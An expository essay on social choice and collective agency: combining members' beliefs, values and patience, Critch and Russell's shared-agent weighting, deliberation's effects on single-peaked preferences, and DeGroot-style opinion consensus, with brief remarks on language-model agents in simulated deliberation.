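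Suppose, for example, that Ana thinks it 80% likely that the council's plot will flood next spring, and Ben thinks it 20% likely. One option affects only Ana, who gains one unit of utility if the plot floods and loses one if it stays dry. Ana wants this option and Ben doesn't care, so the collective has to want it too, which means it must consider a flood more likely than not. Another option affects only Ben, who gains one unit if the plot stays dry and loses one if it floods. By the same reasoning, the collective must consider a flood less likely than not. It can avoid the contradiction only by giving one of them no weight.

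Most writers who discuss the theorem question the Pareto condition. Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) argues that an agreement should count only if the people who agree also share their reasons. His example is a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer, rapidly modernising neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect new goods and ideas to end the old way of life. The others love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to change very little. Everyone votes for the bridge, but at least one group will be badly disappointed. Mongin calls this unanimity spurious because two disagreements, one about values and one about facts, cancel out and look like a consensus. He shows that in the standard expected utility model, there are infinitely many such cases whenever people assign different probabilities and have opposite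 preferences over some pair of outcomes.

Gilboa and colleagues allow that the duel might still go ahead. They claim only that a third party cannot justify it by pointing out that both men want it. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) describes a more sceptical reply to Mongin. Observers can infer people's beliefs from their choices only by assuming that people value an outcome equally in all circumstances. Without that assumption, the same choices fit many combinations of beliefs and values, so nobody can tell from the choices alone which agreements are spurious. Someone who thinks that talk of beliefs means nothing beyond such choices could therefore keep the full Pareto condition and reject Mongin's distinction. This reply is weaker for minds that can inspect one another's reasons, but such inspection may be unreliable, since Xu's linked language models often mistook a partner's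 priority for their own.

### Averaging the beliefs too

If the full Pareto condition is too strong, one can narrow it. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only when all the members agree on the probabilities of the options' possible outcomes. This is enough to restore the weighted sum of utilities, and it also requires the collective's beliefs to be a weighted average of the members' probabilities. In the duel, equal weights give each man a 50% chance of winning, so the collective rejects the duel.

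*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a looser test. A unanimous preference counts if there is a single belief that would justify it for each person if everyone held that belief. Their reason is that tastes cannot be wrong, but when people's beliefs are incompatible, at least one person is probably mistaken. The duel fails this test because the first man would need $p$ to be above 0.8 and the second would need it below 0.2. Mongin's bridge might pass, because if everybody thought there was a small chance of upheaval and a large chance of mild convenience, the modernisers and the traditionalists could both reasonably want the bridge.

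Averaging beliefs has an awkward consequence when new information arrives. Dietrich shows this with another duel, in which the two men have different values as well as different beliefs. The first man values winning at 1 and losing at −5. The second is reckless and values winning at 1 and losing at 0. There are three possibilities, and the first man wins only if he is the stronger:

| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
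|---|---|---|---|
| First man's belief | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second man's belief | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Ordinary average | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Geometric average | 50% | 12% | 37% |

Both men then learn that nobody has a better weapon. Bayes' rule tells them to drop the last column and scale up the other two in proportion. If the collective takes the ordinary average of their probabilities and then updates it, it ends up 83% sure that the first man is stronger. If the men update first and the collective averages afterwards, it ends up 72% sure. With average utilities of 0.5 for a win by the first man and −2 for a win by the second, the duel is worth 0.08 in the first case and −0.19 in the second. So the collective wants the duel if it averages before updating, but opposes it if it averages afterwards. An opponent could exploit this with a series of bets, much as the dean exploited the job candidate.

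Dietrich's solution is to average the beliefs geometrically, which means multiplying probabilities instead of adding them:

$$p(s) \propto \prod_i p_i(s)^{\beta_i}, \qquad \sum_i \beta_i = 1.$$

Here $p_i(s)$ is the probability that member $i$ gives to possibility $s$, and $\beta_i$ is the weight of that member's beliefs. In the duel, this formula gives 80% whichever step comes first. The collective's utility is still a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as Harsanyi said. Dietrich proves that, with at least three possibilities, this is the only method of combining beliefs and values that always obeys Bayes' rule, changes smoothly with the members' views and respects unanimity when the members agree on every probability.

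That last condition is weaker than the one Gilboa and colleagues use, because Dietrich would not require a collective to adopt a probability that its members agree on for conflicting reasons. Some British voters, for example, might have been sure that Brexit would harm the economy because they thought the government's advisers had said so and were honest. Others might have been just as sure because they thought the advisers had denied it and were always wrong.

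Geometric averaging has drawbacks of its own. If a member whose beliefs have any weight gives a possibility zero probability, the collective must too, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Splitting one possibility into two finer ones can also change the collective's probabilities for the others, even though nobody has learned anything. Ordinary averaging avoids this second problem as long as the members' own probabilities don't change. Dietrich replies that in practice they often do, because people who think of new possibilities also revise their views about the old ones.

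### Letting the better forecaster count for more

All these repairs treat the members' willingness to bet against each other as a mistake that the collective should screen out. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, take the opposite view. They consider two parties deciding whether to build or buy an agent, such as a robot, that will act for both of them. To them, an agent is good if they could not replace it with one that is better for one party and no worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

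In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will serve them a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, so both prefer this second policy.

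No robot with fixed weights will follow it. If Alice's interests have more than two thirds of the weight, the robot always gives her the cake. If they have less than one third, Bob always gets it, and in between, the robot splits it. At weights of exactly one third and two thirds, the robot is indifferent and might use the colour to break the tie, but Critch and Russell find that at least one of Alice and Bob still expects less than 27.

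What works is a robot whose weights change with what it sees. An efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of what Alice expects by her beliefs and what Bob expects by his. The part of this sum that concerns red cakes contains Alice's utility multiplied by her weight and her probability of red, and Bob's utility multiplied by his weight and his probability of red. Once the robot has seen a red cake, it should therefore act as if each person's weight were

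$$w_i(o) = \frac{w_i\,P_i(o)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o)},$$

where $P_i(o)$ is the probability that person $i$ gave in advance to the observation $o$. With equal starting weights, a red cake moves the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets all of it.

For a less extreme case, suppose that two members start with equal weights, and that one gives an event a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. If the event happens, the products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If it doesn't, the new weights are 0.125 and 0.875. Beforehand, each member expects, by their own beliefs, to end up with about 69% of the weight, which is why both would sign up.

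The formula looks exactly like Bayes' rule, but it shifts concern towards the person who predicted better, whereas Bayes' rule shifts confidence towards the theory that predicted better. If the same event happens ten times and the two members never change their forecasts, the better forecaster's interests end up with about 59,000 times the weight of the other's. That makes the better forecaster nearly a dictator, even if their values are no better than anyone else's.

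The cake policy also relies on the kind of agreement that Mongin calls spurious. Under any shared belief about the colour, splitting the cake yields a total of 40 and the bet yields 30. Critch and Russell's agent would also hold the duel, because each man values it at 0.5 by his own beliefs. I think the disagreement is about what the collective is for. If it has to persuade separate parties to join, it has good reason to offer the terms they find most attractive. Critch and Russell are mainly interested in this case, and Critch hopes that rival nations would share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. If the members are already bound together and the aim is to do what is best for them as a group, it is hard to see why Bob should lose his half of the cake for guessing its colour wrong.

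Even willing members may regret the deal later. Critch and Russell note that such a contract depends on the parties upholding it after its implicit bets are settled. Bob, for example, has good reason to ask for new terms once he sees a red cake and loses his bet.

### When some members are more patient

Members can disagree about when they want things even if they agree about all the facts. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the number by which someone multiplies the value of a benefit for each year of delay. Suppose Ana's is 0.9, Ben's is 0.5, and the two of them count equally. They can both have a benefit worth 10 now or one worth 13 in a year:

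| | Total value of 10 | Total value of 13, a year later | Collective's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice is about now | $10 + 10 = 20$ | $13 \times (0.9 + 0.5) = 18.2$ | 10 |
| Choice is about ten years from now | $10 \times (0.9^{10} + 0.5^{10}) \approx 3.5$ | $13 \times (0.9^{11} + 0.5^{11}) \approx 4.1$ | 13 |

The collective plans to wait for the 13, but when it repeats the calculation in the tenth year, it takes the 10. Neither member has changed, since Ana would always wait and Ben never would. The collective's plan changes because Ben hardly cares about anything ten years away, so Ana's preference dominates plans for that time, whereas both members care about the present.

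Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, call this present bias and show that every weighted sum has it if members with different discount factors have positive weights. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum values a benefit at time $t$ at $1/(1+t)$ of its immediate value. Psychologists call this curve hyperbolic discounting and often treat it as a quirk of individual minds, but here the collective discounts this way even though none of its members does.

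One might try to fix the problem by giving the collective a single discount factor, such as the average of 0.7. But then it will sometimes reject plans that everybody wants. Take a change of plan that gives Ana and Ben 48 more units of utility now, 140 fewer next year and 100 more the year after:

- Ana values it at $48 - 0.9 \times 140 + 0.81 \times 100 = 3$.
- Ben values it at $48 - 0.5 \times 140 + 0.25 \times 100 = 3$.
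- The collective values it at $48 - 0.7 \times 140 + 0.49 \times 100 = -1$.

Jackson and Yariv use plans of this shape to prove in general that if a collective has a well-behaved utility function, respects unanimity and is time-consistent by their definition, it must have the same discount factor as one of its members. If no two members are equally patient, that member is a dictator. Majority voting doesn't avoid the problem, because votes over plans of this kind produce cycles unless more than half of the members have the same discount factor or the available plans are very limited.

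They also ran an experiment with 60 people at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each participant chose between payoffs for groups of three, in which other participants could later be assigned a place. The payoffs were calculated from invented discount factors. In one pair of choices, two members of the group had factors of 0.2 and 0.9. The participant could give them 105 each, or give them 32 and 144, which is what a payment of 160 one period later was worth to them. The second choice delayed both options by one period. Across several pairs, 75% of the participants showed present bias and only one person was consistent. The rest leaned towards the future or followed no clear pattern. Just under a third chose as if they were adding up payoffs, and the others also gave some weight to equality.

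Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion that collectives have to be time-inconsistent. They separate three properties:

- Stationarity: on any given day, the collective's ranking of two plans stays the same if both move back by the same delay.
- Time invariance: the collective ranks future plans in the same way whatever the date.
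- Time consistency: if the collective prefers a plan today, it still prefers the rest of that plan tomorrow.

Any two of these imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines the first two. What they prove is that a collective with members of unequal patience cannot be stationary, so it has to give up either invariance or consistency. If it gives up invariance, it can keep its plans. To do this, it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year:

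$$w_i(t) \propto w_i(0)\,\delta_i^{\,t}.$$

Ana and Ben start with equal weights. After one year the weights are about 0.64 and 0.36, and after ten they are 0.997 and 0.003. In the tenth year, the collective therefore values the 13 at about 11.7 and waits for it, as planned. The arithmetic is the same as Critch and Russell's, except that weight shifts to the more patient member instead of the better forecaster. In both cases, an efficient plan made at the start gives the members unequal weights later.

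Millner and Heal argue that cutting Ben's weight to 0.3% can be fairer than the alternative, even though it sounds unfair. They imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and split it equally. Ada spends quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who ignores the past and still weighs their futures equally would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would object that Ada has already had her share. Seen this way, the shrinking weight is a fixed weight on everything a person receives from the starting date onwards.

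The defence works best when the same members are there throughout. Millner and Heal contrast the twins with a country that finds oil, where each generation has to decide how much to extract. Each generation will probably decide by its own views, so it is likely to revisit the last one's plan. A collective that constantly gains and loses members is more like the country, and it has no obvious starting date to count from.

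Millner and Heal point out that participants in the experiment never had to stick to a plan. They made separate choices between fixed options, which can reveal a failure of stationarity but not whether people would abandon a plan partway through. That criticism seems right to me. Millner and Heal also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which rejected a single discount factor with fixed weights but found considerable support for weights that shift towards the more patient partner.

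### What would a closer connection change?

The main effect of connection could be to bring the members' beliefs closer together. Mongin cites Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people's updated probabilities must be equal if they started with the same probabilities, updated by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of the results. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's updated probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. They don't need to tell each other what they have seen, because each can infer something about the other's evidence from the other's probability.

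Mongin gives an example of how this can happen. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, put it back, and keep its colour secret. Suppose 1 ball in 100 is white and the rest are black. Each person then judges how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who draws a white ball will think this only 1% likely, since the other ball is probably black. If both draw white, both say 1%, and an ordinary average of their answers is also 1%, which is wrong because they drew two. But once they hear each other's answers, each realises that the other drew a white ball too, and both become certain that the number is even. Geometric averaging also gives the right answer if it is applied to the four possible pairs of balls, because each person rules out the pairs that contradict their own draw.

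*Bayesian social aggregation* makes a related criticism of the condition that Gilboa and colleagues use. The condition can force a collective to adopt a preference that all its members would abandon if they pooled what they know. A planner who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows enough to pool their information.

Once the members share the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem applies again. They all give the same probability to whatever happens, so no member gains weight by predicting better than the others. Critch and Russell derive the fixed weighted sum as a special case of their own result. If the duellists agreed on $p$, at least one of them would not want to fight, whatever the value of $p$.

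The assumption that people start with the same probabilities is the hardest to meet. Critch and Russell instead assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. By Aumann's theorem, rational people can disagree in this way only if they started with different probabilities, and sharing evidence may not remove that difference. Copies of one AI model are more likely than people to share a starting point. Members might also converge by gradually averaging their opinions, but that wouldn't show that they had pooled their evidence.

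Agreement about probabilities also has to be fairly precise. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) consider people who have a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single one. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, both put the chance of some event between 20% and 80%. A reform would give Ann 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and Bob the reverse. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each would expect to gain from the reform at some probability in that range. If the collective respects this shared hesitation, it cannot say so either, even though the reform leaves the two of them 40 worse off in total whatever happens. So even people with identical beliefs can reach a spurious agreement. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a collective that always respects such hesitation can give weight to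 several members' values only if those members all assign the same single probability to each event.

Patience is different from belief, because Ben could learn everything that Ana knows and still want his 10 now. Some impatience depends on facts, such as how long people expect to live, but these facts can differ between members. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he will. The couple could agree about both life expectancies and still want to save at different rates.

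## Does discussion make the members' views easier to combine?

Discussion before a vote may change members' views and make them easier to combine. In the strongest version of this hope, which Jon Elster described in 1986, rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences, and the group would then need no aggregation rule. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, replies that very few real organisations manage to decide purely by consensus. The Quakers are the usual example of one that does.

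### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

A more modest hope is that discussion makes disagreements tidier. Miller (2003) argues that it tends to make preferences single-peaked, in which case majority voting cannot cycle, and John Dryzek and Christian List defended a similar view. List's name for the mechanism is meta-agreement: people agree on what a question is about, even if they disagree about the answer. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, break the process into three steps, with a choice between sources of electricity as their example:

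- People come to see the choice as a trade-off between low cost and a clean environment.
- They learn where each option stands. Coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but dearer, and wind is cleaner and dearer still.
- Each person picks a favourite and ranks the other options by how far they lie from it. Someone who cares most about the environment puts wind first, gas second and coal third.

Nobody who reasons in this way puts gas last, so the three options cannot form a cycle.

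The same could happen on the town council. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo come to compare the uses for their plot of land by money. The options then line up from the car park, which would earn some, to the park, which would cost a little, to the library, which would cost a lot. Ana's ranking (park, library, car park) and Cleo's (car park, park, library) already fit this order. Ben's (library, car park, park) does not, because he ranks the car park above the park even though the park is closer to the library on the line. If he swaps his last two options, the park beats each of the others by two votes to one, which removes the cycle even though all three members still have different favourites.

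Preferences can also become single-peaked for a shallower reason. If people copy the rankings of politicians they identify with, and the politicians' rankings fit a line, the people's rankings will fit it too.

### Before and after a weekend of discussion

List and colleagues tested the idea on Deliberative Polls, for which researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts, and then answer the original questions again. The study covers nine polls with 132 to 343 participants each. Together, the polls covered thirteen issues, and participants ranked three to five options on each.

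Large groups almost never have perfectly single-peaked preferences, so the researchers measured how close they came:

$$S = \frac{m}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of participants and $m$ is the size of the largest subgroup whose rankings all fit one line. The original council scores 2/3, because any two of its members fit a common line but all three do not. For $k$ options and no ties, the lowest possible score is $2^{k-1}/k!$, the share of all possible rankings that fit any given line. That is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five.

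On average, $S$ rose by 0.10. The change depended on how much public attention an issue had already received:

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average $S$ before | Average $S$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | six on Texas electricity policy, one on sharing tax revenue around New Haven | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Moderate | three on the goals of Texas electricity policy | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| High | Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport | 0.75 | 0.74 |

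The high-attention issues had only three options each, which left less room for a rise, but the pattern remains after a rough correction for this. A likely explanation is that people had already discussed the high-attention issues in everyday life. The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on tax sharing in New Haven, where the four options ranged naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing.

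The New Haven poll also contained an experiment, which Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues describe in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. Half the participants discussed the airport first and tax sharing second, and the other half did the reverse. In each group, $S$ for tax sharing rose largely or entirely while that group was discussing it, so the briefing materials alone are unlikely to explain the rise.

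Participants who answered more factual questions correctly at the end also showed larger rises, averaging 0.15 compared with 0.05 for the rest. This suggests that people were doing more than copying politicians. But participants weren't randomly assigned to learn more, so the better informed may have differed in other ways.

On the three high-attention issues, $S$ fell by 0.11 among the less informed. In the Australian poll, this was partly because the best-fitting line changed from one with a directly elected president in the middle to one with a president appointed by parliament in the middle. In an earlier version of the paper, List, Luskin and colleagues (2006) report that the share of less informed participants who fitted the new line rose from 36% to 68%. Their $S$ still fell because 86% of them had fitted the old line before discussion.

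The participants' first choices became more scattered on nine of the thirteen issues, so they did not simply come to agree. In one Texas poll, 72% of those who named a first choice favoured energy conservation before the weekend and only 35% did afterwards, yet $S$ rose from 0.37 to 0.50.

Every issue had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend, so there was no cycle for discussion to remove. The winner changed on eight issues, so discussion often altered the result as well as the pattern of preferences. Participants had learned a good deal in between, so these changes need not count as instability.

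### How much do people have to share?

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that meta-agreement demands much more than it seems to, and may be even harder to reach than agreement on the answer. Sahrani (2025) summarises their reasoning in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*. People have to give the line the same meaning and agree on where every option stands on it. The line also has to represent a conflict between two considerations so sharp that nobody can accept both. Someone who accepts both raises the further question of how to balance them, and their view may no longer fit on the line.

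Some invented penalty points for the sources of electricity show how this can happen:

| | Cost | Pollution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Gas | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Wind | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Everyone can agree that gas lies between coal and wind in both cost and pollution. But a person who cares equally about the two will rank wind first, coal second and gas last. This person accepts the facts and the shared description of the issue but still has preferences that could contribute to a cycle.

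Ottonelli and Porello also think that meta-agreement leaves little room for pluralism. One of their examples concerns three policies on religious schools: banning them, allowing private ones, and funding them publicly. Someone who sees the issue as how available religious education should be, and who prefers a ban to private schools and private schools to publicly funded ones, has a ranking that fits a line from least to most available. Someone else might see the issue as fairness between rich and poor families, and prefer either a ban or public funding to schools that only some parents can afford. To make the second person's ranking fit the same line, discussion would have to change what that person thinks is at stake.

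The objection is strong against the claim that discussion guarantees single-peaked preferences. It is weaker against the poll results, which show only that more people's rankings came to fit a common line. But $S$ depends only on people's rankings, not on their reasons, so the results cannot establish that meta-agreement caused the change.

### What stubborn members do to one another

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, tried the hopeful view on simulated members. Their model, which Sahrani describes and replicates, gives each member a ranking and a bias $b$ between 0 and 1 towards his or her own opinion. One member, chosen at random, announces a ranking. Every listener then moves to whichever ranking $r'$ makes

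$$b\,d(r_i, r')^2 + (1-b)\,d(r_a, r')^2$$

as small as possible, where $r_i$ is the listener's current ranking, $r_a$ is the announced one and $d$ is the distance between two rankings. (The model takes the square root of this sum, which does not affect the choice.) Then another member speaks, and a round ends when everyone has spoken once.

Suppose there are three options, and distance is the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders. With a bias of 0.8, a listener compares these scores:

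| Disagreement with the speaker | Score for staying put | Score for giving way on one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ | $0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0$ |
| All three pairs | $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$ | $0.8 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.6$ |

The listener chooses the option with the lower score, and so ignores a speaker who disagrees on two pairs but moves somewhat toward one who disagrees on every pair.

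This can create a cycle. Suppose Dan and Eve join the council, both ranking the car park first, the library second and the park third. The car park now beats the library by three votes to two and the park by four to one, so the council has a clear winner. Then Ana speaks. Ben and Cleo each disagree with her on two pairs and keep their rankings. Dan and Eve disagree with her on all three, so each gives way on one. The formula allows either of two pairs to change, so suppose Dan ends up with Ben's ranking and Eve with Cleo's. The park now beats the library by three to two, the library beats the car park by three to two, and the car park still beats the park by four to one. Nobody will move again, because any two of the three remaining rankings differ on exactly two pairs.

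By this arithmetic, the danger zone runs from a bias of 0.75 to about 0.83. In Sahrani's simulations, it ran from 0.73 to 0.85. Below that range, listeners moved far enough that no cycles remained. Above it, they did not move at all, so discussion had no effect.

Rafiee Rad and Roy conclude that discussion among strongly biased members tends to create irrational group preferences. They also point out that if members can be indifferent between options, coherent majorities require single-plateaued preferences, in which several neighbouring options may tie for first place, rather than single-peaked ones. They argue that the case for meta-agreement does not extend to single-plateaued preferences.

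The warning about bias deserves attention, but it depends on details. Sahrani reports newly created cycles for only one of the three measures of distance, the one used above. The simulated members also never give reasons or discuss what the issue is about, so the model cannot show what would happen if they did. Sahrani built another model in which members also exchange views on where the candidates stand, and there discussion reduced cycles and raised $S$. But when Sahrani tested the basic version on data from a real Deliberative Poll, it predicted individuals' final opinions less accurately than assuming nobody had changed their mind.

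AI agents can be biased towards their own opinions too. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared a real citizens' panel on a halted construction project with agents running on six language models. When the researchers attributed an opposing argument to an agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides. In five of the six models, agents were least likely to follow a statement if it came from a fellow participant. Discussion between the agents gave much the same results as having each agent think alone, and did not reproduce the panel's changes of opinion.

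### Why one question at a time is not enough

Discussion can change judgments as well as rankings. List (2011), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, represents discussion as a function that takes everyone's judgments beforehand and returns everyone's judgments afterwards. In a simple example, each member adopts the majority view on every statement. In the crab case, this would leave Ana, Ben and Cleo each holding the majority's contradictory verdicts, although all three were consistent before they talked.

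List asks whether any discussion can meet five conditions when the statements are logically linked:

- Universal domain: the members may start from any complete and consistent judgments.
- Rational results: each member's judgments are still complete and consistent afterwards.
- Consensus preservation: if everyone already agrees on every statement, nothing changes.
- Minimal relevance: in at least one case, a member's own starting judgments make a difference to where that member ends up.
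- Independence: what members think about a statement afterwards depends only on what the members thought about that statement beforehand. For some sets of statements, the theorem needs the stronger condition of systematicity.

The only discussion that meets all five is one in which nobody ever changes their mind.

The proof applies a result from the theory of voting to one member at a time. Ana's final judgments depend on everyone's starting judgments, so for her the discussion works like an aggregation rule. A theorem related to List and Pettit's shows that such a rule, if it meets the other conditions, must always copy one fixed person's judgments. If that person were someone else, such as Ben, Ana's own starting judgments would never matter, which would violate minimal relevance. Her final judgments must therefore always match her starting ones, and the same argument applies to everyone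 else.

Giving up minimal relevance allows members to copy all their judgments from opinion leaders. List mentions indoctrination and propaganda as examples, and the Borg would be another. The members' judgments are then as consistent as their leaders', but their own earlier views have no influence on them.

Two of the ways around the voting theorems also work here. If the members' judgments line up from left to right, everyone can adopt the majority view on each statement without contradiction, but that ordering requires a shared outlook before the discussion starts. Members could also adopt only the views that a large majority holds. But they might then accept that emissions are high, and that high emissions will cause warming, without accepting that there will be warming.

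List thinks independence is the most plausible condition to drop. The members would then have to discuss connected statements together. For instance, the three members could adopt the majority view on each of the two premises, and each would then conclude that the experiment is wrong.

But this gives Ben a reason to lie. He thinks the experiment is acceptable, and if he pretends to doubt that crabs can suffer, the majority on that question flips and everyone comes to agree with him about the experiment. List shows that, under fairly general assumptions about what people want, only a discussion that satisfies independence can rule out such incentives. Minds that can read one another's judgments directly would find it harder to lie, so they might discuss connected statements together with less risk than people can.

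### When winning an argument backfires

The vote can go wrong even after an honest discussion. Suppose 17 residents choose between the park, the library and the car park. They eliminate the option that the fewest residents rank first, then vote between the other two.

| Residents | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | park, library, car park | unchanged |
| 5 | car park, park, library | unchanged |
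| 4 | library, car park, park | unchanged |
| 2 | library, park, car park | park, library, car park |

Without discussion, the car park goes out first and the park beats the library by 11 votes to 6. During discussion, the park's six supporters persuade two others to adopt exactly their ranking. The library then goes out first, and the car park, which the six like least, beats the park by 9 votes to 8.

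Adachi, Chung and Kurihara (2023), in *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice*, prove that this is not just a flaw in one rule. No voting rule meets all three of these conditions:

- Non-negative response: if some members move towards other members' preferences through discussion, the result must not leave everyone who did the persuading worse off than without the discussion.
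- Weak Pareto: the rule never chooses an option if everyone prefers some other option to it.
- No universal vetoer: no single member has so much power that he or she can always secure a first or second choice, whatever the others want.

A case with two members gives some intuition for why power concentrates in one person. Ana ranks the park first, the library second and the car park last. Ben ranks the library first, the park second and the car park last. Weak Pareto rules out the car park, so suppose the rule picks the park. Suppose also that Ana originally preferred the car park to the library, and Ben changed her mind. The rule must not leave Ben worse off for persuading her. He now gets his second choice, so the rule cannot have picked the library, his first choice, before he persuaded her. It cannot have picked the car park either, because both of them preferred the park to it. It must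 therefore have picked the park. So if Ana gets her first choice after the discussion, she must also have got it before, much as power over one pair of options extends to other pairs in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

A collective can avoid this result by weakening the Pareto condition, so that the rule only has to choose an option when everyone ranks it first. But the rule may then choose something that every member likes less than an available alternative, even if discussion has made this clear to them all. The collective could also forbid only outright dictators, but it would then have to accept a member who always gets a first or second choice. Adachi and colleagues think that either change sacrifices a core democratic value. Dropping non-negative response would give members less reason to speak, since persuading others might leave them worse off. The collective would also have to give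 up on a rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting preferences, because every such rule satisfies non-negative response.

The theorem applies to rules that must work for any preferences. If the members' preferences are single-peaked on a shared line, choosing the median member's favourite avoids the problem, because someone who moves towards Ana can pull the median towards her but never past her. In the Deliberative Polls, however, almost a fifth of participants had rankings that did not fit the line even on New Haven's airport, the issue with the highest score after discussion (0.81).

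## When do connected minds converge, and whose values prevail?

The Deliberative Polls lasted a weekend, and most participants still disagreed at the end. Closely linked minds would keep responding to one another, and under fairly mild conditions they would all end up with the same view. That view would depend on which minds listen to which others.

### Averaging until everyone agrees

In the simplest model, members repeatedly average what they hear. The psychologist John French proposed a version in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalised it in 1974. French's aim, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), was to measure social power rather than to explain agreement. Each view is a number, and in every round member $i$ adopts

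$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to $j$'s current view. Each member's weights add up to one and stay the same from round to round.

Suppose the town council is discussing how much to care about people in neighbouring towns, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as its own residents). Ana and Cleo never speak to each other, but both speak to Ben. The weights are:

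| | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ben | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Ana starts at 0, Ben at 1 and Cleo at 0.5:

| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.656 |
| Eventually | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The gap between Ana and Cleo halves in every round. The consensus is higher than 0.5, the plain mean of the starting views, because Ben has half the influence and the other two have a quarter each: $0.25 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.625$.

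These shares come from the weights alone. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain that member $j$'s influence $s_j$ satisfies

$$s_j = \sum_i s_i\,w_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j s_j = 1.$$

So a member's influence is the total attention they receive, weighted by each listener's own influence. For Ben this gives $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. Google's PageRank uses a related calculation to rank web pages. If all links are mutual and everyone divides their attention equally among their contacts, a member's influence is proportional to their number of contacts.

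Closer coupling makes members agree sooner, but it doesn't necessarily change what they agree on. If all three council members gave the others half as much attention and kept the rest for themselves, the gap between Ana and Cleo would shrink by a quarter per round instead of a half, but all three would still end up at 0.625.

*Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) gives two conditions that together guarantee a consensus that draws on everybody. Every member's view must be able to reach every other member, directly or through others, and the network must not make views go back and forth forever. Golub and Jackson give the simplest example of views going back and forth, in which two members each adopt the other's view completely and so swap views in every round. A connected network avoids this if at least one member gives some weight to their own current view.

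Consensus of some kind requires even less. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019) states that a group reaches consensus exactly when, after some number of rounds, at least one member's starting view has affected everyone's current view. If everyone listens to one member who listens to nobody, the group meets this condition and converges on that member's starting view.

### When the consensus is also true

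Golub and Jackson ask when such a group would get the right answer to a factual question. Each member's initial estimate is the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. As the network grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero. Otherwise that member's error continues to affect the consensus, however large the network becomes.

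A popular member can prevent this even if he listens to everyone equally. Suppose each of 1,000 members gives half their attention to themselves and half to one celebrity, while the celebrity divides his attention equally among all 1,001 people, including himself. He has about a third of the influence, and would still have that share with a million members. Golub and Jackson prove more generally that a group of limited size will prevent this if everyone else keeps giving it a significant share of attention, even indirectly, as the network grows.

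They also find that the speed of agreement does not indicate its accuracy. A network in which everyone copies one person and a network in which everyone gives equal weight to everyone both agree after a single round, but only the second gets close to the truth as it grows.

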